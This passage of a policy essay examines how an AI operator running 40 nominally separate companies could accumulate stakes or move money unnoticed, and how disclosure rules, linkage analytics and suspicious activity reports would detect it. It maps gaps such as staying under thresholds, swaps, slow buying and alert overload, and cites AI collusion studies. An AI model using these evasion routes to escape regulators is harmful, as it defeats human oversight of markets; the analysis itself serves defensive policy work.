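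Kaplan ruled that TCI was the beneficial owner of the banks' hedge shares under the anti-evasion clause, because it had used the swaps in a plan to avoid reporting. He also found that TCI and 3G had been acting as an undisclosed group since February 2007. SEC staff had told him that a swap holder isn't a beneficial owner if the bank buys, sells and votes for its own economic reasons. Opponents predicted that a ruling like his would upset the market. Paul, Weiss' *New York District Court Finds Violations of SEC Disclosure Requirements* (2008) reported that Kaplan responded by saying London had already tightened its rules without disaster.

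The appeal took three years, and the Second Circuit's *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011) left the question about swaps undecided because the judges disagreed. The court sent the case back for clearer findings on whether the two funds had formed a group to buy the shares they owned outright, and it cancelled Kaplan's order against future violations. It also confirmed that Kaplan could not stop the funds from voting the 6.4% of CSX they had acquired after forming the group, because shareholders had received the information about six months before the vote, so the funds faced little penalty for disclosing late.

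Ralph Winter, one of the appeal judges, thought Kaplan was wrong about swaps. He argued that a swap doesn't help anyone take control unless there is an agreement on the bank's votes or the eventual sale of its shares. If management resists, the investor has to end the swaps and buy real shares at the market price, paying for both. Winter also thought investors needed a clear rule more than a complete one, because courts that guess at motives produce expensive and unpredictable results.

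TCI's behaviour partly supports Winter, since it started buying shares when a board fight looked likely. But by then its swaps had led banks to collect a large block of shares, which would come onto the market when TCI chose. TCI also told CSX that it could turn the swaps into shares at any time. Kaplan's account of the advantage TCI gained from its swaps seems more realistic, though Winter's reading of what the law then required was at least as plausible as Kaplan's.

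Other people noticed TCI well before it filed. TCI had boasted to CSX's managers of owning 14%. A separate antitrust rule required TCI to give notice that it planned to buy more than $500 million of CSX shares, and CSX mentioned this in its public accounts in April 2007. A software operator trying to avoid attention would have no reason to approach the managers, and 40 purchases of 0.2% might each be too small to require an antitrust notice.

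### What each bank could see at Archegos

TCI wanted CSX to know about its position, but Archegos Capital Management, which managed investor Bill Hwang's fortune, had no plan to tell the companies it bet on in 2020 and 2021. It held very large positions in a few companies, mostly through swaps with several banks. US prosecutors said its exposure to the media company ViacomCBS came to more than half of the freely traded shares. Other investors saw no filing that showed this exposure. When share prices fell in March 2021, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for more collateral, and the banks lost more than $10 billion.

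Each bank knew which swaps it had sold to Archegos and which shares it had bought to hedge them, but it couldn't see the swaps that other banks had sold to Archegos. If five banks each held 10% of a company's shares to hedge swaps with the same client, none would know that the client had exposure to 50% of the shares. Some banks asked Archegos about its other positions, but Archegos misled them. A New York jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in 2024.

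These banks failed to learn the total, even though they had a strong financial reason to and had already checked who their client was. Since November 2021, US dealers have had to report their swaps on individual shares to data repositories, which the SEC can consult. That should make another Archegos easier for a regulator to find, because all its swaps would appear under one client. The 40 companies, however, would appear as 40 clients, each with swaps covering 0.3% of the firm.

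### Counting swaps as well as shares

Britain has generally counted cash-settled contracts together with shares since 2009. An investor must give notice on reaching 3% of a UK listed company and again at each further percentage point. The European Union adopted a similar rule in a 2013 directive, with 5% as the lowest threshold that every member state must apply. A swap counts in full because its value follows the share price one for one. An option counts in proportion to how closely its value follows the share price, so Porsche's 31.5% might have been somewhat lower under today's rules.

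The CSX case allows a rough comparison between counting swaps and shortening the deadline. TCI and 3G together passed 5% in shares they owned outright by April 10, 2007. If they were already a group, they had until April 20 to file, and the 2023 deadline would have moved that to April 17. Counting swaps would have caught TCI alone before the end of December 2006, three and a half months earlier. One case can't show how investors in general respond to a rule, and TCI might have taken a smaller position if it had expected to disclose it. Still, the three days gained from the shorter deadline are a small improvement when investors use swaps.

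The SEC proposed a rule closer to the British approach, which would have treated some holders of cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners if they held the contracts with the purpose or effect of influencing control. It dropped the proposal in 2023 and issued guidance instead. Under the SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), the existing rules can already cover the holder if the contract gives the holder power over how the bank votes or sells its shares, if the holder has a right to obtain the shares within 60 days, or if the holder is using the contract to evade reporting. Investors who already have to file a Schedule 13D must also list their cash-settled swaps, as Alston & Bird noted, which makes filings more informative but doesn't require more people to file.

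Under the guidance, a regulator must still prove what an investor agreed or intended. Kaplan could make that finding because he had the fund managers' emails and heard them testify, and he disbelieved much of what they said. An AI operator's logs might record a plan to stay under the threshold more explicitly than emails would, if a court could obtain them. But if an agent was told only to keep costs and attention low, its principal could truthfully deny planning to evade anything. The British rule avoids this difficulty because it counts the contract regardless of why the investor holds it.

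### The proposal the SEC withdrew

The SEC's 2023 reform would have missed most of these cases even as first proposed, because its definition excluded security-based swaps, the kind TCI used (McDermott's *Final SEC Rules Amending Schedule 13G and 13D Beneficial Ownership Reporting*). The SEC intended to cover those swaps separately through Rule 10B-1, which it proposed in December 2021, nine months after Archegos collapsed.

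Under the SEC's proposal, anyone with a large enough swap position would have had to file a Schedule 10B by the next business day, much faster than Schedule 13D requires. For a position in a company's shares, one trigger would have been 5% of the class. The filing would have named the holder and shown the swaps, any holdings of the underlying shares and related instruments, according to AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds and similar investors. The SEC would then have made it public, so other investors, the banks and the company itself could all have seen a position like Archegos's in ViacomCBS.

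Investors had reasonable objections to this kind of publicity. If a fund spends money working out that a company is badly run, early disclosure lets others buy in and raise the price before the fund has finished buying, so it earns less from its research. Rivals could also trade against a fund they knew had a large position. Confidential reports to the SEC would avoid much of this, and the repositories already provide them, but the SEC would have to find time to look through them.

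On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, according to PLI's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Proposed Rulemaking Activities* (2025). Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* and the legal blog Free Writings & Perspectives (2025) both list the swap rule among them. The SEC would have to publish a new proposal to revive it. The withdrawal removed the reason for leaving swaps out of the 2023 reform and left the SEC with the existing definition and the guidance.

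### How many of the 40 companies somebody must link

In the invented example, each company holds 0.2% of a listed firm in shares and 0.3% through swaps. If a rule counts a stake of s for each company, n linked companies with no other holdings in the firm have a combined stake of n × s. The table shows the smallest n that would trigger a filing.

| What the rule counts | Threshold | Counted for each company | Companies that must be linked |
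|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only, as in the United States | More than 5% | 0.2% | 26 |
| Shares and swaps | More than 5% | 0.5% | 11 |
| Shares and swaps, as in Britain | 3% or more | 0.5% | 6 |

The American total must exceed 5%, so 25 companies, with exactly 5%, would not be enough. Suppose an investigator had linked eight of the 40. In Britain, those eight would hold 4% between them and should already have given notice. In the United States, they would hold 1.6% in shares, and the investigator would need to link another 18 companies or prove that the swaps were part of a plan to evade reporting.

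A wider definition makes a link between companies more useful once somebody has found it, but none of these rules helps find one. A person who directs all 40 companies has power over the whole 8% and already has to file, even in the United States, whether or not the law treats the companies as a group (investors who have agreed to act together). But an honest client who asked for a modest portfolio and knows about only three of the companies will count 0.6% in shares and conclude that there is nothing to report, and if there is no person behind the agent, nobody will file.

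The banks might notice what the companies don't report. If one bank sold all 40 companies their swaps, it would hold 12% of the listed firm as a hedge and would have to file in its own name. Its staff might also wonder why 40 small customers wanted the same unusual contract. If the companies used several banks, the signal would be weaker, as it was with TCI.

### A rule that depends on people filing

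Regulators mostly enforce these rules by reading what investors send them. Germany's regulator, BaFin, received 14,408 notices about voting rights between January 2007 and July 2008 and found 622 violations, according to the government's reply to parliament on the Schaeffler case. Many were late notices, which are easy to spot because investors must state the date they crossed the threshold. BaFin found others by comparing an investor's notice with its earlier ones or with other investors' notices about the same company. For options and similar contracts, it found only five violations, all by comparing filings.

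An investor who never files gives the regulator little to compare. BaFin could demand documents once it suspected somebody, but the suspicion had to come from elsewhere. The penalties were also small. By July 2008 BaFin had imposed fines for 32 of the 622 violations, averaging about €4,700, and was still working on 161. It closed the rest with warning letters. The maximum fine for a deliberate violation was €200,000, a minor cost for anyone who could afford 8% of a large listed company. These figures are old and come from one country, but a larger fine wouldn't help with an operator that nobody has identified.

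Trading leaves traces even without a filing. In one week of February 2007, 3G bought 1.9% of CSX, and one of its brokers asked why it had taken a position so unlike its usual ones. On April 2, 3G's purchases made up 89.6% of trading in CSX shares. An AI agent can place orders faster than a person, but it can't buy shares that nobody is selling, and rapid buying pushes up the price. The 40 companies would avoid attention more easily by buying slowly and in small amounts, which software can keep up for months.

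Porsche, Schaeffler and TCI all eventually revealed their positions because they wanted something that required disclosure, such as a takeover or board seats. That may be the most reassuring part of their history, since an operator that wanted open control of a firm would probably have to do the same. But 40 companies that together held 8% of the votes could support the same side at every annual meeting without proposing anything in their own names. At a firm whose other shareholders rarely vote, their votes might decide a close result.

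Stake disclosure also covers only listed shares. It does not cover the operator's bank transfers, its rented chips or a controlling stake in a private company. An operator that only wanted to get rich could hold shares in hundreds of companies, stay far below 3% of each, and comply with the stake disclosure rules in both Britain and the United States.

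## Recognising many entities as one actor without ownership links

If a regulator could show that the 40 companies in the invented example were acting together, it could add up their holdings, and several of the rules described so far would begin to work. Share registers won't show that coordination, because none of the companies owns a stake in another. But lawmakers faced the same problem with human investors and borrowers long before AI agents existed, and under some of their tests, parties with no common owner can count as one.

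### What the law accepts as a link

US stake disclosure rules add up the shares of investors who act together as a "group". According to SEC guidance in the Federal Register (2023), the agency must show at least an informal arrangement, or some coordination towards a common purpose. The members don't have to sign anything or expressly agree, but similar behaviour alone doesn't prove a group, and neither does coincidental contact.

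Courts often have to rely on circumstantial evidence that investors acted together. The SEC's examples include a common plan, shared dissatisfaction with a company's officers, strategy meetings with lawyers, a coordinated pattern of purchases, attempts to recruit others and messages between members. Most of this evidence arises because people have to persuade each other. A single AI system that runs 40 companies has nobody to recruit, so an outsider might see only the purchases.

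The group test matters less if one person gives that system its orders, because that person has to file anyway. It matters more if, for example, three people each control some of the companies and their AI agents exchange messages about what to buy. The SEC would then have to show that the messages reflected an arrangement between the three people. Its guidance excludes contact without "volitional acts", and it isn't clear when a court would treat an agent's message as the act of an owner who never read it.

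Britain's takeover rules rely on a similar idea, "acting in concert". The Takeover Panel, which writes and applies the rules, looks for people who co-operate under an agreement or understanding, even an informal one, to gain or consolidate control of a company or defeat a bid for it. The Panel treats them as effectively one person, according to Baker McKenzie's *Takeover Panel confirms changes to acting in concert definition*. If their combined interests reach 30% of the votes, they may have to offer to buy everyone else's shares. The 40 companies, with 20% in shares and swaps, would be below that threshold.

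The Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of "acting in concert" and related matters* (2022) lists relationships in which the Panel presumes the parties are acting in concert unless they show otherwise. They include companies under the same control, a company and its directors, and a person and their close relatives. An operator could easily choose 40 owners with none of these ties.

The Panel's approach to fund managers fits an AI operator better. If clients give an independent manager absolute discretion over trading, voting and accepting offers, the Panel treats the manager rather than the clients as holding the interest in the shares. It also adds together the discretionary funds run within one group of companies. An AI system that chooses shares for 40 clients does much the same job. But the Code defines a fund manager as a "person", so the Panel would have to identify whoever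 runs the system.

Shareholders can still press for change together without having to make a bid. The Takeover Panel's *PCP 10* (2002) noted that when activists campaign jointly to change a board, control of the company doesn't appear to pass to anyone even if they succeed. The Panel's guidance depends largely on whether the campaign seeks control of the board. In July 2026 the Panel opened a consultation on several of its rules, including those on how voting agreements and promises not to sell shares affect whether shareholders are acting in concert, according to Stephenson Harwood (2026). Some of the guidance on collective action would move to a separate document, but Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that the Panel doesn't intend to change its practice.

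US bank law can find control without an agreement between shareholders. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds 25% of a class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. Since 2020, the more votes an investor holds, the less business it can do with the bank before the Fed presumes control. For an investor with between 5% and 10% of the votes, the Fed presumes control if that business is worth 10% or more of the bank's revenue or expenses. For an investor with 15% or more, the threshold is 2%. The Fed also presumes control when a contract lets one company direct another's general management, however few shares it holds.

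That last presumption would fit an AI-run entity well, because it covers the person who runs a business as well as the person who owns it. But it applies only when the business is a bank or a bank's parent company, so it would not cover an operator that managed a chain of warehouses under the same kind of contract.

The rules on large bank loans go furthest in treating separate entities as one. The Basel Committee's international standard normally limits a bank's exposure to one borrower, or to a set of connected borrowers, to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. Two borrowers are connected if one controls the other, or if one's financial trouble would probably leave the other struggling to repay. Signs of this dependence include earning at least half of one's income from the other and relying on the same source for most funding. Borrowers can be connected without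 having agreed on anything or even knowing about each other.

If one source funded all 40 companies, a bank could treat them as connected without learning who ran them. However, the standard requires banks to look for this kind of dependence only when they have lent one borrower more than 5% of Tier 1 capital. For a bank with $10 billion of that capital, the threshold is $500 million, far more than small companies that pay cash for shares would borrow.

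| Test | What joins the parties | What someone must show | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "group" | Acting together on a company's shares | Some coordination, even informal | Stakes above 5% in listed companies |
| UK "acting in concert" | An understanding about control of a company | Co-operation, or a listed relationship that the parties can't rebut | Mainly combined stakes of 30% and takeover bids |
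| US bank control | One company's influence over a bank | Contracts, directors, business ties or shares | Banks and their parent companies |
| Connected borrowers | Financial dependence or control | That one's trouble would probably spread to the other | Large bank exposures |

A stake disclosure rule could borrow the dependence test, which relies on facts that a bank can check. It would also catch many innocent people. Two suppliers that sell mostly to the same carmaker both depend on it financially, but this does not show whether they plan to vote together.

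### Wolf packs

The hardest human cases involve activist hedge funds, which buy shares to press a company for changes. Several funds may buy into the same company at about the same time, each staying under 5%, and then support the same campaign. Critics call them a wolf pack and suspect them of coordinating. The funds may say they read the same accounts and independently reached the same view.

Investors who expect a buyer to file a Schedule 13D have a reason to buy early, even without an agreement to act together. The SEC cites research that found an average abnormal return of about 7% around the time of such filings, so buying first can be profitable. It also cites a 2014 *Wall Street Journal* report that activists sometimes tell a few favoured investors about their plans days or weeks ahead. Shareholders who sell early lose out because the price doesn't yet reflect the news.

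But another study that the SEC cites found that company insiders often bought shares in the 60 days before an activist's filing, particularly in the last ten. Insiders at the target company are unlikely to belong to the activist's pack, so information can set off parallel buying among people who aren't allies. *Wolf Pack Activism*, by Brav, Dasgupta and Mathews, uses a theoretical model to show that funds could form a pack without communicating, because each is more willing to buy if it expects others to. The model doesn't show how often this happens.

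In 2022 the SEC proposed a rule under which tipping off another investor could by itself create a group. Opponents objected that a fund might receive an unwanted tip about shares it already planned to buy. The SEC dropped the proposal and kept a narrower version as guidance. Under that guidance, an investor that is about to file may form a group with the people it tips if it meant them to buy and they bought as a direct result, but anyone who doesn't buy isn't a member.

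Proving that investors agreed to act together is hard even when they have been in touch. In *Hallwood Realty Partners v. Gotham Partners* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's finding that several investors were not a group, although they had discussed the company and bought into it. In the CSX case, Judge Kaplan had the funds' emails, and the appeals court still wanted clearer findings.

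Some investors think the current test already goes too far. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research organisation whose members include many financial executives, asks the SEC to count investors as a group only if they have an agreement, in its letter *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026). The letter describes a mutual fund and an activist that discuss a company and then separately decide to buy its shares. The Committee fears that officials could later treat the purchases as evidence of a group. The mutual fund might then have to file the longer Schedule 13D, which would present it to the market as an investor seeking influence. According to the Committee, big funds now avoid talking to activists, or only listen to them.

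The evidence for this effect is thin. The letter relies largely on warnings that people sent to the SEC before it issued the guidance, and on a 2025 panel about the rules for Schedule 13G, which SEC staff had also changed that year. The guidance allows shareholders to discuss a company, meet its managers together, submit a non-binding proposal and announce how they will vote. Still, the Committee is right that the SEC doesn't say exactly how much further shareholders can go before they count as a group.

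The Committee's remedy would make covert accumulation harder to prove, because it would require "documented evidence of a meeting of the minds" before regulators treat parallel trading as an agreement. The 40 nominal owners may never have communicated with each other, so a search for agreements between them would find nothing. The evidence would be in each owner's separate arrangement with the operator, which a regulator would need some reason to ask about.

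### Looking for links in data

Investigators can find evidence that several companies are run by one actor in details that unrelated businesses rarely share. A bank can see when several customers log in from the same device. Company records may list the same phone number or address. Payment records show whether several accounts received their first deposit from one source, and where the profits go. Investigators can also compare the timing of transactions and the brokers, suppliers and lawyers that each company uses.

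Each of these signals has innocent explanations. An accountant may manage the banking of 30 clients from one laptop. Thousands of companies may use the same formation agent's address, and customers of the same cloud provider may appear to connect from the same place. The evidence is stronger when several unusual details coincide.

Researchers have tested this kind of linking most openly on cryptocurrency, because anyone can download the records. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues used two rules to group Bitcoin addresses. They assumed that one owner controls all the addresses that fund a single payment, since spending from each address requires its key. They also guessed which address received the payer's change. Refinements such as waiting to see how an address behaved later cut the estimated error rate of the change rule from 13% to well under 1%.

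Even then, the method put 1.6 million addresses in one cluster, including those of two unrelated businesses, the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road. If A links to B and B links to C, the method treats all three as one owner, so a few mistakes can merge very large groups. The researchers had to make the rule stricter again.

Friedhelm Victor adapted the approach to Ethereum, another blockchain, in *Address Clustering Heuristics for Ethereum* (2020). His most productive method used the personal deposit addresses that exchanges often give each customer. If several wallets send money to the same deposit address, the same customer probably owns them. Victor's methods grouped 17.9% of active user addresses and suggested that more than 340,000 owners had several each. The number of wrong groups is unknown because there is no list of the true owners to check them against.

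Courts have accepted such evidence without a published error rate. Prosecutors used software from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis against the operator of Bitcoin Fog, a cryptocurrency mixer. Chainalysis's head of investigations testified that she knew of no scientific evidence for the software's accuracy. The judge still admitted the analysis, and a jury that also heard other evidence convicted the operator in 2024.

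Timing has worked well for detecting fake social media accounts. SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook described in 2014, grouped accounts that performed similar actions at about the same time over a sustained period. It found more than two million malicious accounts in a month. In the company's checks, at least 99% of flagged accounts were malicious, though that figure doesn't measure how many fake accounts the system missed. Those accounts had to act in bulk because somebody was selling likes and followers, which a patient buyer of shares doesn't need to do.

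The methods are harder to test on ordinary companies because no complete list exists of companies that share a hidden controller. Researchers can use networks that leaks or prosecutions have exposed, but a method that does well on those may do worse on networks nobody has found.

### Half a trillion pairs

Suppose that an investigator compares every company in a country that has one million of them. The number of pairs is

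1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

The 40 companies account for only 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 of these pairs. If the method wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it produces about 500,000 false links. Even if it also finds all 780 true links, only about one link in 640 is real. An investigator would therefore have to sort through many innocent companies, even with such a low error rate.

Searching a smaller population gives a very different result. The table is calculated for a case where all 40 companies are in the population and the method finds every true pair.

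| Companies compared | Pairs | False links at one in a million | Share of links that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 500,000 | 0.16% |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 5,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 50 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 2 million | 2 | 99.7% |

An investigator who compares only the 2,000 smallest corporate shareholders of one listed firm therefore has a much easier job than one who searches the whole economy. Under British law, a listed company can ask anyone it believes to have an interest in its shares to say so and to name others who do, and a court can restrict the shares of anyone who doesn't answer. The operator's nominees could lie, but they would then have to keep 40 false stories consistent. The method works only if somebody already suspects that a particular firm is a target, so it offers little help with 40 companies that are only accumulating money.

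Combining signals also helps. Statisticians often use a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969 for matching records about the same person. For each signal, m is the chance that a truly linked pair shares it, and u is the chance that an unrelated pair does. If the signals are independent, then

odds that a pair is linked = starting odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

If a million companies include 780 linked pairs, the odds that a randomly chosen pair is linked are 780 to 500 billion, or about one in 640 million. Suppose that 80% of linked pairs share an address and only one unrelated pair in 10,000 does. A shared address then multiplies the odds by 8,000, to about one in 80,000. If 50% of linked pairs also share a device and one unrelated pair in a million does, a shared device multiplies the odds by another 500,000, to about six to one in favour of a link.

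Matching signals are often not independent. If an accountant's clients share both an address and a laptop, the second match adds almost nothing to the first. An investigator who treated the two matches as independent would be about 86% confident in each link between the clients and wrong about nearly all of them.

Looking for clusters of linked companies can also help. If false links fell at random, the million companies would contain on average only about 0.17 sets of three in which every company was falsely linked to the other two. The operator's 40 companies contain 9,880 sets of three. Even a method that found just one true pair in ten would link all three companies in about ten of those sets, so the operator's network would stand out.

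Real mistakes, however, also come in clusters. A formation agent with 1,000 clients at one address creates 499,500 false pairs, about as many as all the random errors combined, and they look exactly like one tightly linked network. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that a single building in Wilmington, Delaware, was the legal address of more than 285,000 businesses. Investigators can exclude such addresses, but they would then lose the most visible link between the firms of any operator that used one.

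Chaining links causes the opposite problem, because false links can join unrelated companies. Among a million companies, one false link per million pairs gives each company one false link on average. If that error rate doubled and the false links fell at random, about 80% of the companies would join into one cluster. Meiklejohn and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with Bitcoin.

No bank has a million companies to compare, so each would make fewer false links but also miss most of the true ones. If the 40 companies were spread evenly over eight banks, with each company using only one, each bank would have five of them as customers and could compare ten pairs. Without sharing data, the eight banks could compare a total of 80 of the 780 pairs.

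### When separate agents behave alike

AI makes one of these signals, similar behaviour, much weaker. Two human investors who make the same unusual trades within minutes of each other, month after month, probably have some connection. Two companies that use the same model may do so because they gave it similar instructions. If 50,000 of the million companies let one popular product manage their cash, they form about 1.25 billion pairs that could behave alike without a common operator. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, u rises, so a match is weaker evidence of a common operator.

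Switching to different models may not remove the similarity. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The study used test questions rather than investment decisions, but its results suggest that agents whose owners chose different suppliers could still make the same mistakes.

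Agents can also learn to cooperate without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could see only past prices, but they learned to charge more than competing firms would. They typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually raised prices again.

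Those algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, and few real businesses could run that many. Language models start with far more knowledge. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on GPT-4 soon reached high prices without being told to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions changed the prices substantially, so the result may not hold for agents with other instructions.

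The experiment closest to covert accumulation is in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, where Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated speculators that learn by trial and error. The speculators earned more than they would have by competing, without any agreement or communication. In some conditions they learned to hold back and to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In others they were all slow to learn in the same way, and none discovered that trading more aggressively would be more profitable. An outsider would see the same restrained trading in both cases.

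All three experiments concern prices and profits in simulated markets, so they don't show agents with different owners buying up votes in one company. But they undermine any rule that infers an agreement from conduct, because separate owners could gain from coordination that none of them asked for. Under the SEC's guidance, similar trades alone would not make those owners a group.

Officials are already considering a human version of this problem. Many fund managers follow the voting recommendations of the same proxy advisers, firms that research shareholder votes for clients. According to the law firm Freshfields, an executive order of December 2025 directed the SEC to analyse whether this leads investment advisers to coordinate their votes so that they form a group. If common advice can create a group, customers who let the same AI model choose their votes might form one too. Thousands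 of strangers could then each have a duty to report holdings they couldn't know about. Otherwise, software could steer a large block of votes without anyone having to count those votes together.

Evidence of a shared interest would distinguish companies with a common operator from companies run by separate but similar agents. For example, one of the 40 companies might take a loss so that another gains, which independent companies have little reason to do repeatedly. But the simulated traders also gave up immediate profits, because holding back earned them money later, so an investigator would have to check whether the company that took the loss ever benefited from it.

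When companies use the same AI model, shared money trails and log-ins are better evidence of a common actor than similar behaviour is. The model may make unrelated companies behave alike, but it doesn't cause them to receive their first deposit from the same account or send their profits to the same wallet. Shared log-ins still need careful interpretation, since the agents in AISI's security test reused each other's accounts. Payments between the companies are stronger evidence, and each one leaves a record at a bank or on a public ledger.

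## Whether suspicious activity reports lead to action in time

A bank's record of a payment between two of the 40 companies is useful only if somebody reads it while the money can still be frozen. Governments rely on suspicious activity reports to bring such records to investigators who don't yet know whom to look for. But US law sets a firm deadline for only one of the steps between an unusual payment and a frozen account.

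### From payment to freeze

Suppose one of the 40 companies sends $20,000 to a foreign supplier it has never paid before. The bank's software checks the payment against its rules, which might include a limit on transfers to new recipients abroad, and raises an alert. An analyst looks at the account's history and may ask the company for an invoice.

US banks must consider a report when suspicious transactions add up to $5,000 or more. According to FinCEN, they must file if they suspect money laundering, another crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. They must also file if they know of no reasonable explanation for a payment that has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer. A plausible invoice might count as a reasonable explanation, in which case the bank would not have to file on those last grounds.

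A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The period starts when the bank detects facts that justify a report, which may be weeks after the payment. The bank must also telephone the authorities at once about urgent cases, such as laundering in progress.

The report goes into FinCEN's database, which 464 agencies can search. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS, 2026), its criminal investigators lead or join teams in 94 court districts that meet regularly to pick out promising reports and assign them. An investigator with a name can also ask thousands of financial firms at once whether they hold accounts for that person or company. In the 2025 fiscal year, 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 matches. If an investigator had credible evidence of laundering and the names of all 40 companies, this would be a good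 way to find their 200 accounts.

| Step | Who acts | Time it takes in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to alert | The bank's software | Seconds to weeks, depending on how often it checks |
| Alert to suspicion | The bank's analysts | No fixed limit |
| Suspicion to report | The bank | Up to 30 days, or 60 without a suspect |
| Report to investigation | FinCEN and law enforcement | No fixed limit, and often no investigation |
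| Investigation to freeze | Investigators and usually a court | Days in some fraud cases, otherwise months or years |

Filing a report doesn't freeze anything, so the customer can normally keep using the account. In the 40-company example, the operator could move

200 accounts × $20,000 a day × 30 days = $120 million

while the banks prepared their first reports, and $240 million if they took 60 days. These totals again measure flow, not wealth.

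Some countries have a process for pausing suspicious payments. A British bank that finds a payment suspicious can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making it. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal normally blocks the payment for another 31 days.

US authorities can also act quickly when a victim complains. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program asks foreign counterparts to stop stolen money before thieves withdraw it. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims reported $362.6 million through the program, and its partners froze $182.2 million, about half. But fraud victims know which payment to trace and have every reason to hurry, while covert accumulation may have no victim who notices it.

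The delay matters less if the operator keeps what it has gathered. It can't sell 8% of a listed company overnight without pushing down the price, so an investigator who arrives three months late may still find the shares. Cash and cryptocurrency are easier to move, and an operator might move them as soon as a bank closed one of its accounts.

### A hundred thousand false alarms

A very good monitor could still overwhelm the people who read its alerts. Suppose that a country has 100 million bank accounts, of which the operator controls 200. The monitor flags 90% of the operator's accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It produces 180 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so

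share of alerts that are true = 180 / (180 + 100,000) ≈ 0.18%

or about one in 560. Some of the "false" alerts might uncover other crimes, but they wouldn't help anyone find the operator.

| Operator's accounts caught | Other accounts wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 180 | 100,000 | 0.18% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |
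| 90% | 0.01% | 180 | 10,000 | 1.8% |
| 45% | 0.001% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

Catching all of the operator's accounts would barely help. A monitor that missed more than half of them but raised a hundredth as many false alarms would be much more useful, since an investigator could realistically work through its 1,090 alerts. Finding one account might also lead to others.

*Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites benchmarks of about two hours for an average suspicious activity report and up to 21 hours for a complex one. At two hours each, the 100,000 false alerts would occupy about 100 people for a year. Analysts dismiss many alerts faster than that, but a quick look is more likely to miss a patient operator.

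### Why banks report too much

Banks can report alerts to the government instead of sorting them carefully. Economist Előd Takáts modelled this in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf". In the model, a bank knows things about its customers that the government can't check. The government punishes the bank for failing to report laundering that later comes to light, but not for unnecessary reports. As the fines rise, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious. Eventually investigators can't tell from the reports which customers the bank really suspects.

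A simplified version shows how this happens. A bank that wants to minimise its costs will report a transaction if

p × F > c

where p is the chance that the transaction will expose the bank to a fine for staying silent, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report. Suppose that a report costs $100 and that any true alert the bank ignores leads to a fine. If the fine is $10,000, the bank reports only when p is above 1%. An unexamined alert from the monitor above has a 0.18% chance of being true, so the bank has to look for more evidence before it files. If the fine is $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the cheapest policy is to report all 100,180 alerts without examining any of them.

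Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report, which would give banks a reason to be selective about what they report. The fee is politically awkward because a government would be charging banks for obeying the law.

Financial firms in the US filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022, according to Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). FinCEN received 4.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025), and 4.8 million in 2025. Judge and Kashyap caution that the growth has several possible causes, including more fraud, better detection and new duties for firms other than banks.

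Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, looked for an effect on convictions. They compared reports in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions up to 2016. At first they found that countries with more reports had more convictions, with diminishing returns. The relationship had the form

convictions = a × reports^b, with b below 1

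If b were 0.5, a country would need four times as many reports to double its convictions. But reports and convictions both rose over time. When Jensen and colleagues controlled for this shared trend and for differences between countries, the relationship between them was no longer statistically significant.

The result doesn't prove that reports are useless. Countries define them differently, and one good report may matter more than 1,000 poor ones. Jensen and colleagues also describe research in which the Netherlands received fewer reports and won more convictions, while the opposite happened in the United States. That research linked the difference to the more cooperative relationship between Dutch banks and their regulators. These findings fit Takáts's model, although other differences between the two countries could also explain them.

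### Failure inside the bank

Some banks don't over-report, despite the threat of fines. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to a felony conspiracy charge over money laundering. It faced more than $3 billion in penalties, and regulators capped its assets, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

The Justice Department said that TD's automated system left about 92% of the bank's transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. That included all domestic transfers through the ACH system, which Americans use for salaries and bills. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One used accounts in the names of nominees and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

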